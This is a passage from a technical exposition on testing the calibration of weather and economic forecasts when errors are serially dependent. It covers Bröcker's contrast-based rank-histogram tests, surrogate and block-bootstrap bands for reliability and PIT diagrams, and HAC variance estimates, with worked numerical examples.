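Bröcker's test replaces the counts in the bars with a few contrasts. A contrast gives each rank a weight, and the weights add up to zero. One contrast may detect a slope in the histogram and another a U shape. For an ensemble of three members, which has four possible ranks, suitable scores are:

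| Rank of the outcome | Score for slope | Score for U shape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.34 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.45 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.45 | −1 |
| 4 | 1.34 | 1 |

If all ranks are equally likely, each score has mean 0 and variance 1, and the two scores are uncorrelated. Given N cases, the analyst

1. finds the rank of each outcome and looks up its scores;
2. adds up the scores for each contrast and divides by √N, which gives a vector d;
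3. estimates the covariance matrix V of d, starting from the variances of 1 and adding, for each lag from 1 to L − 1, the average product of scores that far apart, in both directions;
4. computes dᵀV⁻¹d and compares it with a chi-squared distribution that has one degree of freedom per contrast.

The third step can stop at lag L − 1 because a calibrated forecaster's errors have no covariance at longer lags. The lead time therefore determines how many lags to include, whereas other long-run variance estimators require the analyst to choose the number.

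Suppose a test uses a single contrast, and 100 three-step forecasts have an average slope score of 0.25, so d = 2.5. The classical statistic is 2.5² = 6.25, with a p-value of 0.012. If the estimated covariances are 0.5 at lag one and 0.25 at lag two, V is 1 + 2 × (0.5 + 0.25) = 2.5. The corrected statistic is 6.25 / 2.5 = 2.5, and the p-value rises to 0.11.

### A large correction and a small one

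Bröcker applied the test to simulated seven-member ensembles for the autoregressive series. The ensembles were calibrated by construction. In one run of 100 ten-step forecasts, the classical test gave a p-value of 0.0019, which would normally count as strong evidence of miscalibration. The corrected test gave 0.72.

The result of a single run could be due to chance, so Bröcker repeated the experiment 1,000 times, each with 400 forecasts, using contrasts that test for slope and U shape. The corrected p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be for a calibrated forecaster, while the classical ones clustered near zero.

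The correction hardly mattered in a second experiment. Bröcker simulated a two-dimensional fluid flow, fed noisy observations of it into a copy of the model, and randomly perturbed the result to create ensembles. He tested 300 forecasts at each of three lead times (5, 10 and 20 steps). With two contrasts, the p-values were 0.79, 0.75 and 0.52, respectively.

The histogram for 20 steps seemed to slope slightly, so Bröcker tested it again for slope alone. He admits that he chose this contrast after seeing the data. The p-value was 0.33 with the correction and 0.27 without it. The estimated variance was 1.27 times the usual one, although a lead time of 20 allows a factor of up to 20. Lead time therefore sets only an upper limit on the dependence, and an analyst who always widened the band by a factor of √20 would miss many real faults in forecasts of such a flow.

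### Temperature forecasts at six stations

A flat rank histogram, like a flat PIT histogram, can hide faults that cancel out, such as forecasts that are too warm on cold days and too cold on warm days. *Stratified rank histograms for ensemble forecast verification under serial dependence* (Bröcker and Bouallègue, 2020) extends the test to several histograms at once, one for each kind of forecasting situation, or stratum.

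They allow two ways of forming the strata. The first uses something the forecaster knew in advance, such as the forecast wind speed. The second uses the average of the ensemble members and the outcome together. The ensemble average alone would not work. When it is high by chance, the outcome tends to rank low among the members, so even a calibrated ensemble would have a sloping histogram in the stratum with high averages. Including the outcome in the average removes the problem because it treats the outcome like any other member.

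Bröcker and Bouallègue applied the test to five-day temperature forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The ensemble had 50 members, and the data covered six stations on 361 days in four winters, from December 2015 to February 2019. There was one forecast a day, so L was 5. They used two contrasts and three strata, based on temperature at the first four stations in the table and on forecast wind at the last two.

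| Station | p-value, single histogram | p-value, three strata | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salla, Finland | 0.011 | 0.0007 | Too warm on cold days |
| Sankt Peter-Ording, Germany | 0.070 | 0.11 | No clear fault |
| Cork, Ireland | 0.00001 | 0.0005 | Spread too wide, mainly on warm days |
| Beauvais, France | 0.23 | 0.011 | Opposite biases on cold and warm days |
| Slatina, Romania | 0.00004 | 0.0002 | Too cold in light wind, slightly too warm otherwise |
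| Monte Real, Portugal | 0.0005 | 0.006 | Too cold in all winds |

Stratification is meant for cases like Beauvais, where the single histogram looks fine but the histograms for the separate strata do not. But the evidence is weaker than the p-value of 0.011 suggests, because Bröcker and Bouallègue tried two kinds of strata at every station, and Beauvais passed with a p-value of 0.15 when the strata were based on wind.

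At Slatina, the single histogram has a U shape, which usually means too little spread, but judging by the strata, two opposite biases seem to have produced it. At Cork, part of the excess spread may come from the random noise that Bröcker and Bouallègue added to every ensemble member to represent the difference between a grid cell and a single weather station. They think a fault in the forecast model is more likely, since the excess appears mainly on warm days.

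The study does not report uncorrected p-values, so it can't show how much serial dependence mattered at these stations. The cap gives a rough idea, since at L = 5 the correction could divide a chi-squared statistic by at most 5. With two contrasts, a p-value of 0.00001 corresponds to a statistic of about 23, which the largest possible correction would reduce to 4.6, with a p-value of 0.10. The verdict at Cork therefore relies on reasonably good estimates of the correlations.

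### Estimating the covariances

Without contrasts, the test would need far more data than is available. An ensemble of 50 members has 51 possible ranks, so three strata give 153 counts and more than 11,000 variances and covariances to estimate. Using two contrasts per stratum reduces the counts to six sums, with 21 variances and covariances. Bröcker and Bouallègue put the error of these estimates at about 25%, using 361/5 ≈ 72 as a pessimistic effective sample size. With only two contrasts, the test can detect a slope or a U shape but may miss other patterns, such as a wave.

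The estimated matrix can also fail to be positive definite, which means it implies a zero or negative variance for some combination of the scores. The test statistic is then meaningless. Suppose 100 ten-step forecasts have independent scores with variance 1. Each of the nine estimated covariances has a standard error of about 0.1, so twice their sum has a standard error of about 0.6. The variance estimate is 1 plus twice that sum, and it falls below zero about one time in twenty.

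This happens less often with a longer record, and some other estimators prevent it by giving less weight to longer lags. But the true variance can also be zero. Suppose a river's level on each day is an independent draw around a fixed average, and a forecaster predicts the day's change in level two days ahead. The right forecast is always zero, so the errors are the daily changes, which add up over any period to the last level minus the first. The variance of this sum does not grow with n, so the variance divided by n tends to zero and the chi-squared limit fails.

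Bröcker had to assume in his 2021 paper that the true matrix is positive definite, because he knows of no general condition that guarantees it. Scores with a known variance of 1 help, because this variance often dominates the total. The river is an extreme case, but it shows that dependence within the lead time can make the correct band narrower than the usual one.

### Seasons and trends

At longer lead times, the covariances have to be estimated by averaging over the record, so the test requires stationary and ergodic scores. The weather need not be stationary, because a warming trend that adds the same amount to the outcome and to every ensemble member does not change the ranks. A forecast model that follows the trend can therefore have stationary ranks in a changing climate. The trend must not affect the strata either, which can be achieved, for example, by making them depend only on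 differences between members.

Cycles do little harm if they are much shorter than the record, as the daily cycle usually is. Seasonal cycles are harder to deal with. Suppose forecasts are too warm in summer and too cold in winter by the same amount. The histogram has no slope over complete years, but it does over an 18-month record with two winters and one summer. Bröcker and Bouallègue restricted their data to winters for this reason and see no general remedy for seasonal cycles.

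Bröcker simulated 600 months of rain whose distribution followed a seasonal cycle, which violates the assumption of stationarity. The p-values for calibrated forecasts were still uniform over 1,000 repetitions, probably because the record contained 50 complete cycles. Ignoring the correlations had a larger effect. It made the p-values clearly too small for forecasts of rain categories four months ahead, though less so when the forecasts were split into strata.

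Bröcker and Bouallègue argue that trends as long as the record are a problem for all statistical verification, because past performance then no longer indicates future performance. Upgrading the forecast model halfway through the record has the same effect. In their work on sequential tests, Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel point out that the character of forecast errors often changes over time.

One-step forecasts are less exposed to this problem. Their errors are uncorrelated under the hypothesis of calibration, and the forecasts supply the variances, so there is no dependence to estimate from the record. A rejection of a one-step forecaster is therefore hard to attribute to a trend in the weather. A pass is harder to interpret, because miscalibration in different periods can cancel out.

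### A one-step test without bins

Reliability diagrams have so far benefited from these results mainly at a lead time of one step. Bröcker (2022), in *Uniform calibration tests for forecasting systems with small lead time*, proposes a test that needs neither bins nor an isotonic fit. It sorts the cases by forecast and follows the running total of the errors,

R(x) = Σ (Yₜ − pₜ) / √(Σ pₜ(1 − pₜ)),

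where the upper sum includes only cases with forecasts up to x and the lower sum includes all cases. The test statistic is the largest distance of R(x) from zero.

If the forecasts are calibrated given past information, R behaves in large samples like Brownian motion whose variance grows faster where forecasts are common and uncertain. The differences in growth don't affect the distribution of the path's largest distance from zero, so the same threshold applies to all forecasters. That distance exceeds 2.24 with a probability of 5%. The theorem requires stationary, ergodic cases and forecasts that can take any value.

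Bröcker checked the test on events derived from an autoregressive series with a coefficient of 0.8. The outcomes were strongly dependent, and the test did not correct for this dependence. In 5,000 runs per setting, with 91 to 728 cases, the test rejected calibrated yes-or-no forecasts 3.6% to 4.9% of the time at a nominal level of 5%. These rates support the martingale argument.

The test also applies to forecasts of a mean or a quantile. Bröcker used it on 1,000 one-day temperature forecasts for Nuremberg, with forecasts and outcomes both measured relative to the normal temperature for the date. The observed temperature should fall below the forecast median half the time, and overall it roughly did, with a p-value of about 0.2. But it fell below the median too often when the median was under the seasonal normal and too rarely when the median was above it. These errors cancel in the final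 total but not in the running total, which gave a p-value of 0.001.

Bröcker also drew an ordinary reliability diagram for the probability that Nuremberg would be warmer than normal. He warns that its consistency bars need careful interpretation because they ignore temporal correlation. For one-day forecasts, the warning seems stronger than his own argument requires. If the forecasts are calibrated given past information, the errors in each bin are uncorrelated, so the bars are about the right length for testing that hypothesis. The warning matters when testing only whether events occur as often as the forecasts say, because a forecaster like Ben meets that standard but his observed frequencies still fall outside the bars too often.

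The same distinction applies to the day-ahead forecasts at Niamey. If the forecasters knew each day's rain before issuing the next forecast, L was 1. In that case, dependence between days cannot explain apparent miscalibration if the forecasters claim to have used all past information, but it can if they claim only to have the right frequencies.

### Reliability diagrams at longer lead times

For L above 1, Bröcker suggests splitting the record into L series, each containing every Lth case. Within each series, the forecaster knows the previous outcome before issuing the next forecast, so the one-step test is valid. Someone with 361 five-day forecasts would run five tests on about 72 cases each and reject calibration if any p-value is below 1%. The 1% threshold keeps the overall error rate at or below 5%, even though the five tests are not independent. The method needs no covariance estimates,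 but each test has only a fifth of the data. Sequential tests can use the same split.

An analyst could also draw a separate binned diagram for each of the L series, with the usual consistency bars. This would show which series are miscalibrated, but with 72 cases spread over ten bins, most bars would be very long. Alternatively, the analyst could pool all the cases in a single diagram and make the bars √L times as long as usual.

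No sharper band exists yet for longer lead times. In 2018, Bröcker called reliability diagrams a plausible next application of his results. In the 2022 paper, he reports that the running total of errors still has a normal limit at longer lead times under additional assumptions. However, that limit is no longer a simple Brownian motion, and it depends on correlations that the analyst would have to estimate for every pair of forecast values.

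Bröcker's theorem does not directly cover isotonic diagrams, even for one-step forecasts. It describes the path of the running total of events only as a whole, while the PAV estimates depend on how that total behaves over ever narrower ranges of forecasts. The usual CORP consistency band is probably close to correct for one-step forecasts that are calibrated given past information, but nobody has proved it.

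## Resampling methods that keep the time dependence

An analyst who cannot assume uncorrelated errors has to preserve the dependence when resampling. Pinson and colleagues do this by simulating new series of PIT values with the same correlations as the observed ones. These series can be given the flat distribution of a calibrated forecaster, so they lead to consistency bars. Block bootstraps instead draw runs of consecutive cases from the record and join them. Because the resampled cases are real, they keep any miscalibration in the forecasts, and the method leads to confidence bands.

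### Surrogate series of PIT values

Pinson and colleagues call their simulated series surrogates. The idea comes from signal processing, where any series can be written as a sum of waves with different frequencies. The correlations in the series depend on the size of each wave but not on its phase, which is the point in its cycle where the wave starts. Replacing the phases with random ones therefore gives a new series with the same correlations.

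The periodogram of a record gives the squared size of the wave at each frequency. It is very noisy, because it comes from a single record. The spectrum is its average over all the records that the same process could have produced. For a record of N PIT values, the method

1. ranks the values, replaces them with evenly spread numbers between 0 and 1 in the same order, and transforms these to a standard normal scale;
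2. estimates the autocorrelations Cₖ of the transformed series and combines them into a smooth spectrum, g(ω) = (1/2π) Σ λₖ Cₖ cos(ωk), with weights λₖ = ½[1 + cos(πk/M)] for lags up to M and zero beyond;
3. draws a new periodogram by multiplying g at each frequency by a random number with mean 1 (a chi-squared variable divided by its degrees of freedom);
4. gives every wave a random phase and adds the waves up, which produces one surrogate series;
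5. counts the share of surrogate values below each quantile of the normal distribution, such as below 0 for the median;
6. repeats steps 3 to 5 about 1,000 times and takes the 5th and 95th percentiles of the shares as the ends of a 90% bar.

The ranking in step 1 imposes calibration by replacing the PIT values with evenly spread numbers. Even if 60% of outcomes fell below the forecast median, half of the surrogate values fall below it on average. The order of the values stays the same, so a week of low PIT values stays low.

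The bars would be wrong without step 3, which draws a fresh periodogram. The method builds on an older algorithm by Theiler and colleagues that keeps the observed periodogram and changes only the phases. After step 1 the transformed values average exactly zero, so every surrogate with the same periodogram would also average zero, and the share of its values below the median would hardly vary. For 400 values whose correlation at lag k is exp(−0.3k), the bar at the median would be only about a third of its correct length. A fresh periodogram lets the average vary, provided that frequency zero is among the frequencies drawn. The frequencies in the paper's formulas start at 1, which seems to leave out zero, but the accurate coverage in its simulations suggests that the program included it.

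Pinson and colleagues also considered fitting an autoregressive moving-average model to the transformed values and simulating from it, but they preferred surrogates because a wrongly chosen model could badly distort the bars.

### Coverage in simulations

The simulation used 1,000 series of 400 PIT values for each of two correlation patterns, all from calibrated forecasters. The weaker pattern has correlation exp(−0.3k) at lag k, as in the worked example with 400 forecasts. The stronger pattern fades more slowly and has a cycle of 12 steps, with correlation ½[1 + cos(2πk/12)] × exp(−0.1k). Pinson and colleagues counted how often the observed shares fell inside 90% bars at 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95%.

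| Pattern | Quantile | Independent resampling | Surrogates, smallest M | Surrogates, largest M | Surrogates, true spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 5% | 66.7% | 86.7% (M = 12) | 91.1% (M = 36) | 90.4% |
| Weaker | 50% | 56.3% | 86.0% (M = 12) | 88.7% (M = 36) | 90.6% |
| Stronger | 5% | 57.7% | 86.8% (M = 24) | 91.1% (M = 60) | 90.9% |
| Stronger | 50% | 45.4% | 83.3% (M = 24) | 90.1% (M = 60) | 90.6% |

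Across all quantiles, bars from independent resampling had coverage of 54% to 67% under the weaker pattern and 45% to 60% under the stronger one. The surrogate bars had coverage of 83% to 91%, depending on M.

A small M makes the bars too short because the weights λₖ shrink the estimated correlations. At M = 12, a correlation at lag 6 gets a weight of only one half. Under the weaker pattern, the weighting lowers the estimated inflation factor of the transformed values from 6.7 to 5.2. That alone would reduce coverage at the median to about 86%, which is what the simulation found.

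A large M also has a drawback, since it brings in estimates at long lags that are mostly noise. A common rule is M = 2√N, which gives 40 for 400 cases. Pinson and colleagues conclude that the method is not very sensitive to M. The table supports this over the range they tried, where even the worst choice of M did far better than assuming independence.

However, the test favored the method. The simulated series were linear and Gaussian on the transformed scale, as the method assumes, and Pinson and colleagues chose the values of M after looking at periodograms of the simulated series.

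### Wind power in western Denmark

Pinson and colleagues applied the method to forecasts of total wind power in western Denmark, where wind capacity was about 2.5 gigawatts. Each hour, a new forecast gave 18 quantiles of power output for each of the next 43 hours. They examined the 42-hour-ahead forecasts in three periods.

| Period | Forecasts | M (hours) | Quantiles that look wrong by eye | Quantiles outside their 90% bars |
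|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2006 | 600 | 48 | 45% to 80% | None |
| Spring 2007 | 600 | 48 | 10% to 65% | 10% to 55% |
| Summer 2007 | 800 | 84 | None | None |

The bars changed the conclusion for autumn, because the visible departure from the diagonal was within the range expected from chance. For spring, they confirmed most of the suspected faults.

The summer set had the most forecasts but also the widest bars. If the forecasts were independent, a sample of 800 would have bars about 13% narrower than a sample of 600. For the summer bars to be wider, the inflation factor had to be more than a third larger than in the other periods, so the dependence in summer must have been considerably stronger. The 800 hourly forecasts cover only 33 days, which may include only a few separate weather systems.

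With bars that long, the clean result for summer is only weak evidence of calibration.

### Where the surrogate bars can mislead

The surrogates reproduce only correlations. That is enough for a linear Gaussian series, whose correlations fully determine its behaviour, but real forecast errors can depend on each other in ways that correlations do not measure.

Suppose outcomes fall above or below the forecast median at random, like coin tosses, but extreme outcomes (those below the 5th or above the 95th percentile of their forecasts) cluster because the forecaster misjudges how unsettled the weather is. The indicator of extreme outcomes has a correlation of 0.5 from one day to the next, 0.25 over two days and so on. The transformed PIT values are then uncorrelated, because their signs are random, and the surrogates are pure noise. The bar at the median is correct, but at the 5% quantile the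 true inflation factor is 1.9, and a 90% bar covers only about 76% of the time. A correlogram of the squared values would reveal the problem, but the surrogate method cannot correct it.

The bars are also pointwise. In spring, the shares at all nine quantiles between 10% and 55% lay outside their bars, but neighbouring shares come from nearly the same outcomes, so this is much weaker evidence than nine independent results would be. Pinson and colleagues suggest simultaneous bands as an extension.

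*Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (Pohle, Zahn and Lerch, 2026) builds simultaneous bands for forecast scores, and the same method would work here with the existing surrogates. For each surrogate, an analyst would divide the deviation at every quantile by that quantile's standard deviation and record the largest result. The 90th percentile of these maxima would then replace the usual multiplier of 1.645 for all the bars. The cruder Bonferroni correction would use a multiplier of 2.79 for 19 quantiles, making the bars 70% longer than the usual multiplier does.

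A more basic difficulty is that the method allows for any correlation in the data, so the more the forecaster neglects recent information, the longer the bars become. As at Horns Rev, such bars are suitable for testing the frequencies alone, but not for testing calibration given past information.

The weaker simulation pattern shows how much depends on this choice. With 400 PIT values, the correct 90% bar at the median is:

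| Correlation that the hypothesis allows | 90% bar at the median |
|---|---|
| None (lead time of one step) | 0.46 to 0.54 |
| At lags 1 and 2 (lead time of three steps) | 0.43 to 0.57 |
| At any lag | 0.41 to 0.59 |

If 58% of outcomes fall below the forecast median, the forecasts pass with the last bar and fail with the other two.

Chevillon (2014), in *Multi-step Forecast Error Corrections*, proposes a correction that fits a moving average to the PIT values. In this model, each value is a weighted sum of the latest few shocks, so correlation stops after a fixed number of lags, as it should for a correctly specified forecast several steps ahead. Chevillon reports that the technique appears reliable in simulations and on real data.

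The surrogate method could impose the same restriction by setting λₖ to zero at and beyond the lead time, although an abrupt cut-off can produce a negative spectrum at some frequencies. In the Danish application, the lead time was 42 steps, so a forecaster who was calibrated given past information would have no correlation at lags of 42 hours or more. With M = 84, the summer bars include correlations at lags of up to 83 hours, so part of their length may come from a fault in the forecasts.

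### Block bootstraps

The ordinary bootstrap for verification scores draws single forecast-outcome pairs with replacement. *Confidence intervals for verification scores*, a guide from the Australian weather and climate research partnership CAWCR, describes this procedure and recommends drawing blocks of pairs instead when the data are strongly correlated in time or space. A block keeps neighbouring cases together in their original order, so a resample can include a whole wet spell of several days.

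Consider a record of eight days:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Rain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The moving block bootstrap, which Künsch introduced in 1989, uses all overlapping blocks of a fixed length. With a length of three, a block can start on any day from 1 to 6. Three blocks are enough to fill eight places. If the random draws give starting days 4, 1 and 5, the program strings together days 4–6, 1–3 and 5–7, then drops the final day to get back to eight cases:

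| Day drawn | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Rain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This resample has three wet days instead of four. The analyst would fit a reliability curve to it, repeat the draw and the fit many times, and take percentiles of the curves at each forecast value.

Each block keeps its forecasts and errors in their original order, so nearby days with similar forecasts still fall in the same bin or PAV group. In the example, the two forecasts of 0.2 stay together, as do the dry days that followed them.

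Moving blocks use the ends of the record less than the middle. Day 1 appears in only one of the six possible blocks, while day 3 appears in three. It rained on half of the original days, but the resamples average about 40% rain because most of the wet days are near the ends. The circular block bootstrap avoids this by joining the end of the record to its beginning, so a block starting on day 8 continues with days 1 and 2. Every day has the same chance of selection, and the resamples average 50% rain. In *Fixed-b Subsampling and Block Bootstrap*, Shao and Politis (2012) mention the circular method as a way to avoid this centring problem and note that the two methods agree in large samples.

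The stationary bootstrap draws block lengths at random by starting a new block after each case with a fixed probability, such as one in five for an average length of five. This makes the resampled series stationary, whereas blocks of fixed length leave joins at regular intervals. *Estimating Extremal Dependence in Univariate and Multivariate Time Series via the Extremogram* (2011) uses the stationary bootstrap to put confidence bands around a measure of how extreme events cluster in time. This application is close to forecast verification because the resampled series consists of zeros and ones.

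Random block lengths also add noise. With an average length of five, one block in five contains a single case. *Generalised block bootstrap and its use in meteorology* (2016) proposes a compromise in which the block length varies only slightly and its average need not be a whole number.

### Choosing the block length

Every join between blocks breaks the dependence. In a block of length l, only a share 1 − k/l of the cases has a partner k steps later in the same block, so the bootstrap shrinks the correlation at lag k to that share of its value. Longer blocks reduce this loss, but fewer of them fit into the record. Their averages also all lie closer to the average of the whole record than to the true value, which again biases the estimated variance downward.

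For Ben, whose true inflation factor is 3, both effects are easy to calculate. The estimated factor averages about

| Block length | 100 cases | 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

With 100 cases, the average estimate is at most about 2.3 at any block length, so a nominal 90% interval would cover at most about 85% of the time. Coverage would be somewhat lower still because the estimate is also noisy. Its typical error is roughly a quarter of its value with blocks of 5 and half with blocks of 20.

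As the record gets longer, the block length must grow without limit, but more slowly than the record. Pohle and colleagues cite theory in which the best length grows like N^(1/4), where N is the number of cases. The theory doesn't give the multiplier, which depends on the unknown dependence in the data. Methods exist for choosing the length from the data for a single series, but they know of none for several series at once. They recommend rounding N^(1/4) down, multiplying by three, and checking a few other lengths. This gives a block length of 9 for 100 cases and 12 for 400.

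Meteorologists have often used the square root of the record's length instead, which gives 10 and 20. *Block bootstrapping technique*, a tutorial for the Python verification package scores, describes this practice but warns, following the statistician Eric Gilleland, that blocks should be much longer than the dependence lasts and much shorter than the record. Some records are too short for any block length to meet both conditions, such as a single 90-day season in which errors stay correlated for three weeks.

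Pohle and colleagues tested their rule on forecast scores simulated as first-order autoregressive series, with 1,000 repetitions per setting. They computed 90% intervals for one skill score.

| Lag-one correlation | Cases | Single cases resampled | Blocks resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 89.2% | 86.5% |
| 0 | 400 | 91.2% | 90.4% |
| 0.3 | 100 | 76.3% | 83.9% |
| 0.3 | 400 | 77.6% | 88.6% |
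| 0.6 | 100 | 57.4% | 77.6% |
| 0.6 | 400 | 56.8% | 85.7% |

Resampling blocks of cases instead of single cases helps a great deal when the cases are dependent and does little harm when they are independent. More data improve the block intervals but not the single-case intervals. With 100 strongly dependent cases, though, the block intervals still miss the true value more than twice as often as they should.

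The same paper compares two economic models' quarterly forecasts of US growth, inflation and interest rates over 116 quarters. Resampling blocks of nine quarters instead of single quarters roughly doubled the width of the pointwise band for the skill score.

Shao and Politis found the same shortfall in coverage for 95% intervals for the mean of 100 cases, with block lengths from 3 to 16. The shortfall grew as the dependence got stronger. Standard theory treats the block length as a negligible fraction of the record. Under that assumption, p-values are uniform if the hypothesis is true. Shao and Politis instead use the actual fraction, such as 0.1, work out how the p-values are then distributed, and adjust the nominal level to correct for the difference. In most of their simulations, the corrected intervals were slightly wider and had better coverage. For a series with negative correlation,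 the correction widened intervals that were already too wide.

Ukkonen points out in *Confidence intervals for forecast verification measures in meteorology using a three-dimensional block-bootstrap* that the usual block bootstrap is unsuitable for non-stationary series. Changing the block length does not solve this problem. If a weather service upgraded its model halfway through the record, one resample might draw two thirds of its blocks from the old model and another only one third, although the old model always accounts for half of the real record.

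### Thunderstorm forecasts over tropical waters

In *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2024) put block-bootstrap bands on CORP diagrams. They evaluated the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's daily thunderstorm probabilities for the tropical waters north of Australia from December 2022 to February 2023. An event was at least one lightning strike within 10 kilometres of a grid point, and the grid points were about 6 kilometres apart.

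The study compared an automated system, the official forecasts that meteorologists produce by editing its output, and a new version of the bureau's lightning guidance. A CORP diagram for each shows the forecasts for the first day, with a 95% confidence band from 1,000 circular block resamples. All three overforecast thunderstorms at most probabilities, but the new guidance did so less than the automated system.

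Confidence bands are the right choice here, because the bureau wanted to know how to correct the forecasts. (Loveday and colleagues go wrong when they apply the diagram. They advise someone who acts at a 40% risk to act when the automated system gives about 23%. But if the system forecasts too many thunderstorms, that person should wait for a forecast above 40%.)

Another diagram in the same study uses blocks that extend over both directions of the grid and over time, with a length in each dimension equal to the square root of that dimension's size. For 90 days, each block covers about nine days, so each resample contains only about ten blocks in time. The blocks must also extend over space because one storm system covers many grid points on the same day. The official forecasts add further dependence because meteorologists raise the thunderstorm probability to at least 30% wherever the chance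 of rain exceeds 34%, so large areas can receive exactly 30% on the same day and enter the diagram as a single group.

A nine-day block is probably too short for this region. Its summer storms come and go with the monsoon, which often has active and quiet phases lasting weeks. If the forecasts miss part of that pattern, their errors will persist for longer than a block, and the bands will be too narrow. But only three or four longer blocks would fit in the season. Joining the end of the record to its start doesn't help either, because it places the last day of February next to the first of December.

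No published study appears to have measured the coverage of block-bootstrap bands on reliability diagrams, whether binned or isotonic. The simulations by Pohle and colleagues are the closest guide for binned diagrams, because a bin's event frequency, like a skill score, is a ratio of averages. They suggest moderate undercoverage in bins with plenty of cases. Coverage could be much lower in sparse bins, where all the cases may come from one or two blocks. For isotonic curves, the ordinary bootstrap is also unreliable even when cases are independent, and resampling in blocks does not fix this.

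PIT diagrams have somewhat better support, because Shao and Politis tested confidence bands for the distribution function of a dependent series, the kind of curve a PIT diagram shows. With 200 cases, the traditional bands covered the true function too rarely, and Shao and Politis's correction brought coverage closer to the nominal level in most settings. These bands use subsampling, which evaluates each run of consecutive cases separately and rescales the results, instead of joining blocks into a full-length record.

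### From confidence bands to consistency bands

Block resampling gives confidence bands because it keeps each outcome with its forecast. If it rains on half of the days when a forecaster says 70%, it also rains on about half of the 70% days in a typical resample. The resampled curves therefore scatter around the estimated curve, not the diagonal.

For a binned diagram, the analyst can shift the resampled frequencies to the diagonal by subtracting the bin's observed frequency from each one and adding the bin's average forecast. Their spread then gives a rough consistency bar whose length reflects the dependence. This works if the forecasts are not too far from calibrated. If it rains on 70% of the days with a 95% forecast, the shifted bar is about twice as long as it should be, because outcomes with a probability of 70% vary much more than those with a probability of 95%.

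Corradi and Swanson (2001), in *Bootstrap Conditional Distribution Tests In the Presence of Dynamic Misspecification*, apply the same idea to PIT values. They use a block bootstrap to estimate how large the greatest distance between the PIT diagram and the diagonal can be by chance. Their hypothesis is weaker than calibration given all past information. Suppose tomorrow's inflation depends on the last two months, but a forecaster uses only the last month and gets the distribution right given that month. The PIT values are then uniform but generally not independent. A test that assumes independence can reject this forecaster, while theirs is designed not to.

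Corradi and Swanson's bootstrap also allows for the error from estimating the model's parameters on the same record. They report that the test performs well in simulations with as few as 500 observations, which is equivalent to more than 40 years of monthly inflation forecasts.

Shifting doesn't work for isotonic curves, because the scatter of the PAV estimate depends on the slope of the true curve. Where the estimated curve is flat, the resampled curves vary differently from those of a calibrated forecaster, whose true curve is the diagonal. To reproduce a calibrated forecaster's variation, the resampling would have to generate new outcomes with the forecast probabilities and the right dependence between them.

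Gneiting and Resin keep the issued forecasts fixed and redraw only the outcomes, independently of one another. Their scheme can be extended to dependent outcomes by simulating a dependent series of uniform numbers Uₜ, for instance by the surrogate method, and recording an event whenever Uₜ is no larger than the forecast pₜ. Since every Uₜ is uniform, each event has exactly its forecast probability, and the PAV curves scatter around the diagonal. For Ben's 70% forecasts, a normal series with a lag-one correlation of about 0.72, transformed to uniform numbers, gives outcomes with the required correlation of 0.5.

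The strength of the dependence still has to be estimated from the record. It would be better to do this by adjusting the simulated series until the errors Yₜ − pₜ have the same autocorrelations as in the record than by computing a randomized PIT for each outcome. The randomized PIT is a number drawn between 0 and pₜ after an event and between pₜ and 1 otherwise, and these random draws weaken the correlation. With forecasts of 50%, uniform numbers with a correlation of 0.69 produce outcomes with a correlation of 0.5, and the randomized PIT values computed from those outcomes have a correlation of only about 0.38.

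The analyst would also have to decide which of those autocorrelations a calibrated forecaster may have. If the forecasts are calibrated given past information, only the autocorrelations at lags shorter than the lead time can be nonzero, so at a lead time of one step the scheme reduces to independent draws.

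## Long-run variance estimates and linear recalibration

An analyst can also allow for dependence without resampling by estimating the long-run variance from the record and using it in the usual formula for an interval or a test. Economists have long used this approach to compare forecasters and to check whether a straight line fitted to forecasts and outcomes lies on the diagonal. Dimitriadis and Puke extend it to the miscalibration component of a score.

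### Weighted sums of autocovariances

Simply adding up all the sample autocovariances does not give a usable estimate of the long-run variance. Those at long lags are mostly noise, and once the analyst has subtracted the sample mean, the full sum is always exactly zero. The usual estimator gives less weight to longer lags and none beyond a cut-off:

V = γ̂₀ + 2 Σ wⱼ γ̂ⱼ, with wⱼ = 1 − j/M for lags j below M.

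Here γ̂ⱼ is the sample autocovariance at lag j, and M is the bandwidth. Newey and West proposed such declining weights in 1987, which ensure that V is never negative. Bröcker's estimator gives full weight to every lag shorter than the lead time, so it can be negative.

Economists call these estimators HAC, for "heteroskedasticity and autocorrelation consistent". Heteroskedasticity means the terms have unequal variances, as the errors of yes-or-no forecasts usually do.

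### Comparing two forecasters' scores

Diebold and Mariano's 1995 test checks whether two forecasters have the same expected score. It takes the difference dₜ between their scores in each case and divides the average difference by its standard error, √(V/n). If the forecasters are equally good, the result is approximately standard normal in large samples. This approximation requires the differences to be stationary and only weakly dependent, as *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) points out.

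Suppose two rain forecasters have a record of 100 days. The first has the worse Brier score, by an average of 0.02, and the daily differences have a standard deviation of 0.09. With M = 4, the calculation is:

| Lag | Autocorrelation of differences | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.150 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.050 |

The products add up to 0.575, so V is 0.09² × (1 + 2 × 0.575) ≈ 0.0174 and the standard error is 0.0132. The test statistic is 0.02/0.0132 ≈ 1.5, with a p-value of 0.13. Treating the days as independent would give a statistic of 2.2 and a p-value of 0.03.

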